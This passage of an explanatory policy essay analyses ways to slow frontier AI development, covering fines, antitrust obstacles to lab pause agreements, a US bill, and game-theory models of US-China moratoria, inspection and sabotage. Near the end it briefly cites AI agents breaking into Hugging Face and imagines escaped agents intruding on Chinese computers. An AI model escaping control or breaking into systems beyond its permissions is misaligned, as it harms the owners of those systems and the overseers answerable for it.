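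A fine would therefore have to exceed 2.67 per cent of what the lab stood to gain. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. For a lab worth $2 trillion, the fine would come to about $53 billion for each month gained, or $107 billion if officials caught only half of all breaches. A looser speed limit would need smaller fines, because breaking it would add more danger than breaking a stricter one, and the lab would bear part of that danger itself.

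Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training avoids this problem, because a lab whose training run is blocked gains no head start, and nobody has to estimate what one would be worth. A threat to block training is also more believable than a threat by rivals to race in response, since officials can carry it out without making the technology more dangerous. Blocking works only if officials learn of the run before it finishes, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the labs.

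The table compares the measures on the points that decide whether a slowdown would hold.

| | Effect on the gain from speeding up | Who could detect a breach | Response to a breach | Labs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | None | Evaluators at Anthropic | None | One |
| White House Accord | None | No speed limit to breach | None | Five developers and Nvidia |
| Embedded evaluators | Shorten a secret lead | The evaluators | None without a law or agreement | One, or all by law |
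| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Delays the use of a lead in research | Evaluators, fairly easily | Whatever the law provides | All, by law |
| Power to block training | Removes it if officials act in time | Officials, with evaluators' help | Loss of the training run | All, by law |

### Why a firm agreement is a legal risk

The labs could try to write most of these terms into a contract among themselves. Felstead explains why their lawyers might advise against it.

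American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk rises with the firmness of the arrangement:

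| Form of the pause | What holds a lab to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, since the labs have agreed nothing |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's tests trigger the pauses | Moderate, since one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | Commitments, inspections and penalties | High, possibly illegal per se |
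| A statute requires the pause | The law | Largely removed |

Someone suing the labs would have to prove that they had made an agreement and what its terms were. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, an inspection system and a list of penalties would prove both. The same terms would also let each lab rely on the others. A vague understanding would be safer for the labs in court, but it would give a nervous lab little reason to hold back.

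The labs could argue that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. Even so, a lab could face years of lawsuits and have to pay three times the damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

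The fear of lawsuits can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two labs get 3 each by slowing together, and a lab that races alone gets 2. If each expected legal trouble to lower its payoff from a joint slowdown by 0.5, it would have to be 67 per cent sure, instead of 50 per cent, that its rival would slow before doing so itself. If the expected loss were between 1 and 2, each lab would do better by racing whatever its rival did, though both would still prefer slowing together to racing together.

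Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than speed limits. Gan notes that federal guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to work on common standards. Yet even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators called on all the leading labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Such a framework would be close to the riskiest form of agreement, and the legislators' letter can't make it legal.

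A statute would largely remove the antitrust obstacle, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. It would also create penalties that the labs can't lawfully impose on each other. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. New guidance would help, but it would not bind the states.

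### What Congress has to work with

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that deals with oversight of the most advanced systems. The bill came only seven weeks after the draft. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

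The full title promises risk oversight, national transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. These would help officials detect when a lab breaches a limit on AI development, but a slowdown also needs the limit itself. The state laws and bills that lawmakers are drawing on have the same emphasis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that those in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts all centre on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

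LawAI, a legal research institute, gives another reason for a statute: the federal government has been controlling AI models with powers that were not designed for that purpose, may not be lawful when used this way, and give the affected company no due process. These problems also matter for a slowdown, because a lab is more likely to accept a limit if it can predict when officials will step in and knows they will treat its rivals the same way.

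According to LawAI, Trahan said that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded her to support the draft. In Ding's model of safety warnings, such an announcement can make rivals hurry, but this one also helped produce a bill that might restrain them.

### Who would gain from a speed limit

Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Large labs can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than a new company can, and a slowdown would give the large labs more time to profit from their existing models.

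Some evidence supports this suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework OpenAI wrote for federal regulation. OpenAI worked out *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state laws, in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. Preemption would free a company from state rules at once, while the obligations it accepted in return would depend on methods and institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

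But a lab's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. In Gan's main case, a common rule more than triples the labs' expected payoff because it makes them much more likely to survive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the rule raises their payoff by only about a fifth. So the less dangerous a critic believes AI to be, the more reason the critic has to look for another motive behind the labs' support.

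Anthropic's delay is some evidence of good faith, since a company that only wanted protection from competitors would not slow down before they did. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had set the company back by more than a few days.

The details of a rule are more informative than its sponsors' motives. An equal limit on speed keeps the labs in their current order, which benefits the leader. A limit on capability that rises with safety knowledge lets followers catch up while the leader waits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. A leading lab that supported a limit on capability would be hard to accuse of protecting its lead.

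Lawmakers have tried to spare small companies by applying their rules only to labs with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this frees them from the burden. The exemption also creates a problem for a slowdown, because a new lab with rich investors and no sales could legally race to catch up with the labs that had slowed. A threshold based on computing power would cover that lab and still exempt most startups, though lawmakers would have to lower it as training became more efficient.

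Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

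## Judging a slowdown between the United States and China

An American law could hold every American lab to a slow pace, but it would have no force in China. In Gan's model of domestic labs, the best common rule lets them use only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and keeps racing. The rival takes about 13.6 months to overtake labs that follow this rule.

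A race between states also differs from a race between companies. Winning can bring a state security as well as money, no court can force a great power to keep an agreement, and a state that catches its rival cheating can attack the rival's project.

### When the prize is security

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Suppose ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, so each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the paused state's security falls to −2. If both pause or both advance to 12, each state's security stays at 0.

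Rivalry makes slowing down alone worse for a state, but it also reduces what the state gives up in a joint slowdown. A state that cared only about its relative position would give up nothing, whereas a lab would give up revenue. A joint slowdown is still hard to reach because each state would gain by advancing alone.

### The case that a slowdown cannot hold

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. An American offer to slow down would achieve nothing if China would race regardless.

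In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries would behave this way. In their model, each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents the added risk of war, misuse or loss of control.

Suppose that arriving first is worth 11 and arriving second is worth 1, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Accelerating alone then gains it 0.3 × 10 = 3, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 5, they are in an assurance game. In the assurance game, a country must be at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will not accelerate, which is the gain of 3 divided by *c*.

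If its rival accelerates, a country in this model always does better by accelerating too, however great the danger, because it bears *c* either way.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with a permanent race as the punishment for cheating. Suppose that the gain is still 3 and the cost 1, and that a round of joint restraint earns each country 0.2 more than a round of racing, while a lone racer earns 0.5 more. The threat of a permanent race then keeps both countries slow until the chance that AGI arrives in the next round passes about 35 per cent. Beyond that point, too few rounds are expected to remain for the punishment to deter cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends another RAND model to shared risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create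 conditions for cooperation.

The RAND report doesn't estimate which game the two countries are in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public statements from Beijing about getting there first. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. This suggests that Washington isn't sure that winning the race is all that matters.

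Some evidence supports Bessent's view. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) mention in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a Chinese company is competing, but not that Beijing would refuse a pause if it could check that the Americans had stopped.

### When a moratorium serves each side

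Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a disaster would have to be before a moratorium on superintelligence served each state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to take every precaution, and one of them eventually builds the system. The system is safe if the state that built it paused, and safe with a probability *s* of 0.85 if that state raced. They base the 15 per cent chance of an unsafe system on surveys of AI researchers.

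A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* if a system is uncontrolled. A lead of Δ multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^(Δ/σ), where σ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a paused rival adds 1 − *s*, or 0.15, to a state's lead, so it multiplies the odds by *e*^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

If two states are level, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, then *B* is 1.5, and a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time. If *C* is 3, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.33, while pausing together is worth 0.50.

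| Cost of disaster *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

The formulas behind these changes use *P*, a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a paused rival if

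*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For level states, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. When *C* falls between these values, a moratorium depends on trust. With a *C* of 3, each state needs to be 48 per cent sure that the other will comply.

The RAND model has no second threshold. If either country races, both suffer the full harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends only on the winner, so a country that pauses alone still makes the world safer if it wins. Which assumption is better depends on whether a careful winner could stop a reckless loser from finishing its own system.

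Both thresholds fall when a burst of speed has less effect on who wins or when there is less to win. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, and cutting *W* to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one state always builds it, so σ works more like contest sensitivity in reverse.

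The thresholds are also probably too low, because they rest on the assumption that a state that pauses removes all the danger. If careful development still carried a 5 per cent risk and racing gave the same boost, level states would pause together only if *C* were above 2.69, rather than 1.59.

Nobody can measure *C*, so governments act on what they believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that it outweighs the fear of losing. Bessent's remark suggests that at least one senior official puts *W* close to 1 and *C* much lower than the model requires.

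### What a large lead changes

A lead affects the two sides in opposite ways. The table applies the same formulas to three leads, again with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. A state pauses when the loss from a disaster exceeds the number shown.

| Lead | Leader, if follower pauses | Follower, if leader pauses | Leader, even if follower races | Follower, even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
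| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

As in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader has room to be careful, while the follower takes risks to catch up. With a lead of 0.2 and a *C* of 3, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower wins 38 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

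With the same lead and a *C* of 5, both states pause without any need for trust, because the follower knows the leader will pause regardless. Two evenly matched states at that *C* could end up pausing or racing. A large lead can therefore help or ruin a slowdown, depending on how much the follower fears a disaster.

The leader could also make losing less bad for the follower. If the loser of a safe contest received 30 per cent of the winner's payoff, the follower's threshold at a lead of 0.2 would fall from 3.56 to 2.19, so the follower would also pause at a *C* of 3. But the follower would have to trust the winner to share.

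In Gan's model, a lead gives the leading country time to be careful even if it acts alone. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but it gains less from them as it catches up. A leader that stops with a six-month lead therefore stays ahead for 12 months. If it spends that time on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27 per cent.

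A lone pause is probably less effective than this suggests. The leader has no lead left at the end, and Gan assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other one. If the follower's work also remains dangerous until it finishes, a 12-month lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. If nobody else is developing AI, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. If a follower is racing, the same limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up at a very dangerous stage.

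### What inspectors can see

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement called Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only where auditors could watch it.

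Chips and data centres suit inspection because they are hard to hide. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so sales records can help inspectors estimate how many a country has. A large data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity, which satellites and grid records can reveal. Inspectors can tell from power use that chips are busy, but they need access to the computers to know reliably whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

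Better algorithms are much harder for inspectors to detect than large stocks of chips. A small team could discover a way to train a model with less computing power and keep it secret until its country broke the agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips would then no longer be enough to verify that both countries were complying.

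Inspections can also endanger the country that accepts them. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. For example, an attacker could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets.

### Why an agreement has a clock

An agreement can become less safe over time even while both countries comply fully. Gan assumes that both stop capability research but keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme launched later has more chips and closes the gap in less time.

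In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from cheating undetected, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. If a country discovers a breach in time, it restarts development, and both get 1.0. Being caught in time therefore lowers a cheating country's payoff by 2.2, so a 32 per cent chance of it is enough to deter cheating. At that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

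Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, and monitoring becomes more expensive.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
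| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement can't last beyond that. This date isn't a forecast, because the national payoffs and the price of monitoring are invented, but how it changes with the model's inputs is more informative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
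| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower's own research is 42 per cent as fast as the leader's, instead of 13 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Hidden progress in algorithms would have much the same effect as faster growth in computing power, because it lets a secret programme do more with the same chips. The agreement also ends sooner if the leader expects to do well in a race, because the follower then has less to gain from pausing and more to gain from cheating.

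The gap in computing power is one of the most important inputs. In Gan's model, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. That figure was not measured but comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a rival is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If China's real position is closer to the last two rows of the table, a pause would need much cheaper monitoring to begin.

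Export controls can give the leader more time by widening its lead over the follower. In Gan's model, if the leader stops, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower adds 2.9 months. Protecting research secrets may therefore help more than restricting chips, though the model doesn't include how difficult each would be.

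More danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. The example uses milder risks than Gan's takeoff scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If a race has a 28 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that neither country will pay for the monitoring for long.

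### Attacking a rival's project

A state might respond to a breach by sabotaging the rival's project instead of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed making this a standing threat, which they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would disable its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary.

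Sabotage has an advantage over racing as a punishment, because it can take away what the cheating country gained without making AI more dangerous. Suppose a country in Gan's example discovers a breach, and sabotage has a 50% chance of restoring the pause. If sabotage fails, the country races. Sabotage is then worth 1.75 on average, compared with 1.0 for racing immediately. But if a nuclear war would lower the country's payoff by 100 on the same scale, sabotage is better than racing only if it raises the chance of war by less than 0.75 percentage points.

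Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is believable. They argue that cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They add that a government might still take the risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis, who identifies changes the plan would need before it could deter anyone.

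Sabotage also doesn't solve the problem of detection, because a state has to find a secret programme before it can attack it. Fear of attack gives its rival a reason to hide data centres or spread them out, so in an agreement that relied on both inspections and sabotage, the threat of sabotage could make inspections less effective.

The possibility of attack is also one reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs that make racing attractive: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A rival that shares those beliefs has reason to attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would weaken liberal democracy and make people more likely to lose control of AI. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

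The argument is weaker if Rendall and colleagues are right that leaders would hesitate to attack, since the race would then be less dangerous for the leader. The risk of losing control would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also argue that a state influences what its rival does, so racing can lead the rival to race too.

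### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments took some steps towards cooperation in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline.

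Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* that economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit. In November, Bessent said the AI dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

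The incident channel could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. If a swarm of escaped American agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick, honest call could stop Beijing from retaliating. The channel would be especially valuable if either side relied on threats of sabotage.

But the announced steps set no limit on development, so neither government has anything to verify. The talks could give each side more reason to hurry. Former American officials told Chow that such talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and news that a rival is close behind can make the country in the lead speed up.

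Joint safety research would require less of both governments than a pause. Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed even if other proposals fail, and it would give whichever country finished first a better chance of controlling its system. But if neither country agreed to slow down, safer methods might lead both to speed up, as they do for the American labs in Gan's domestic model.
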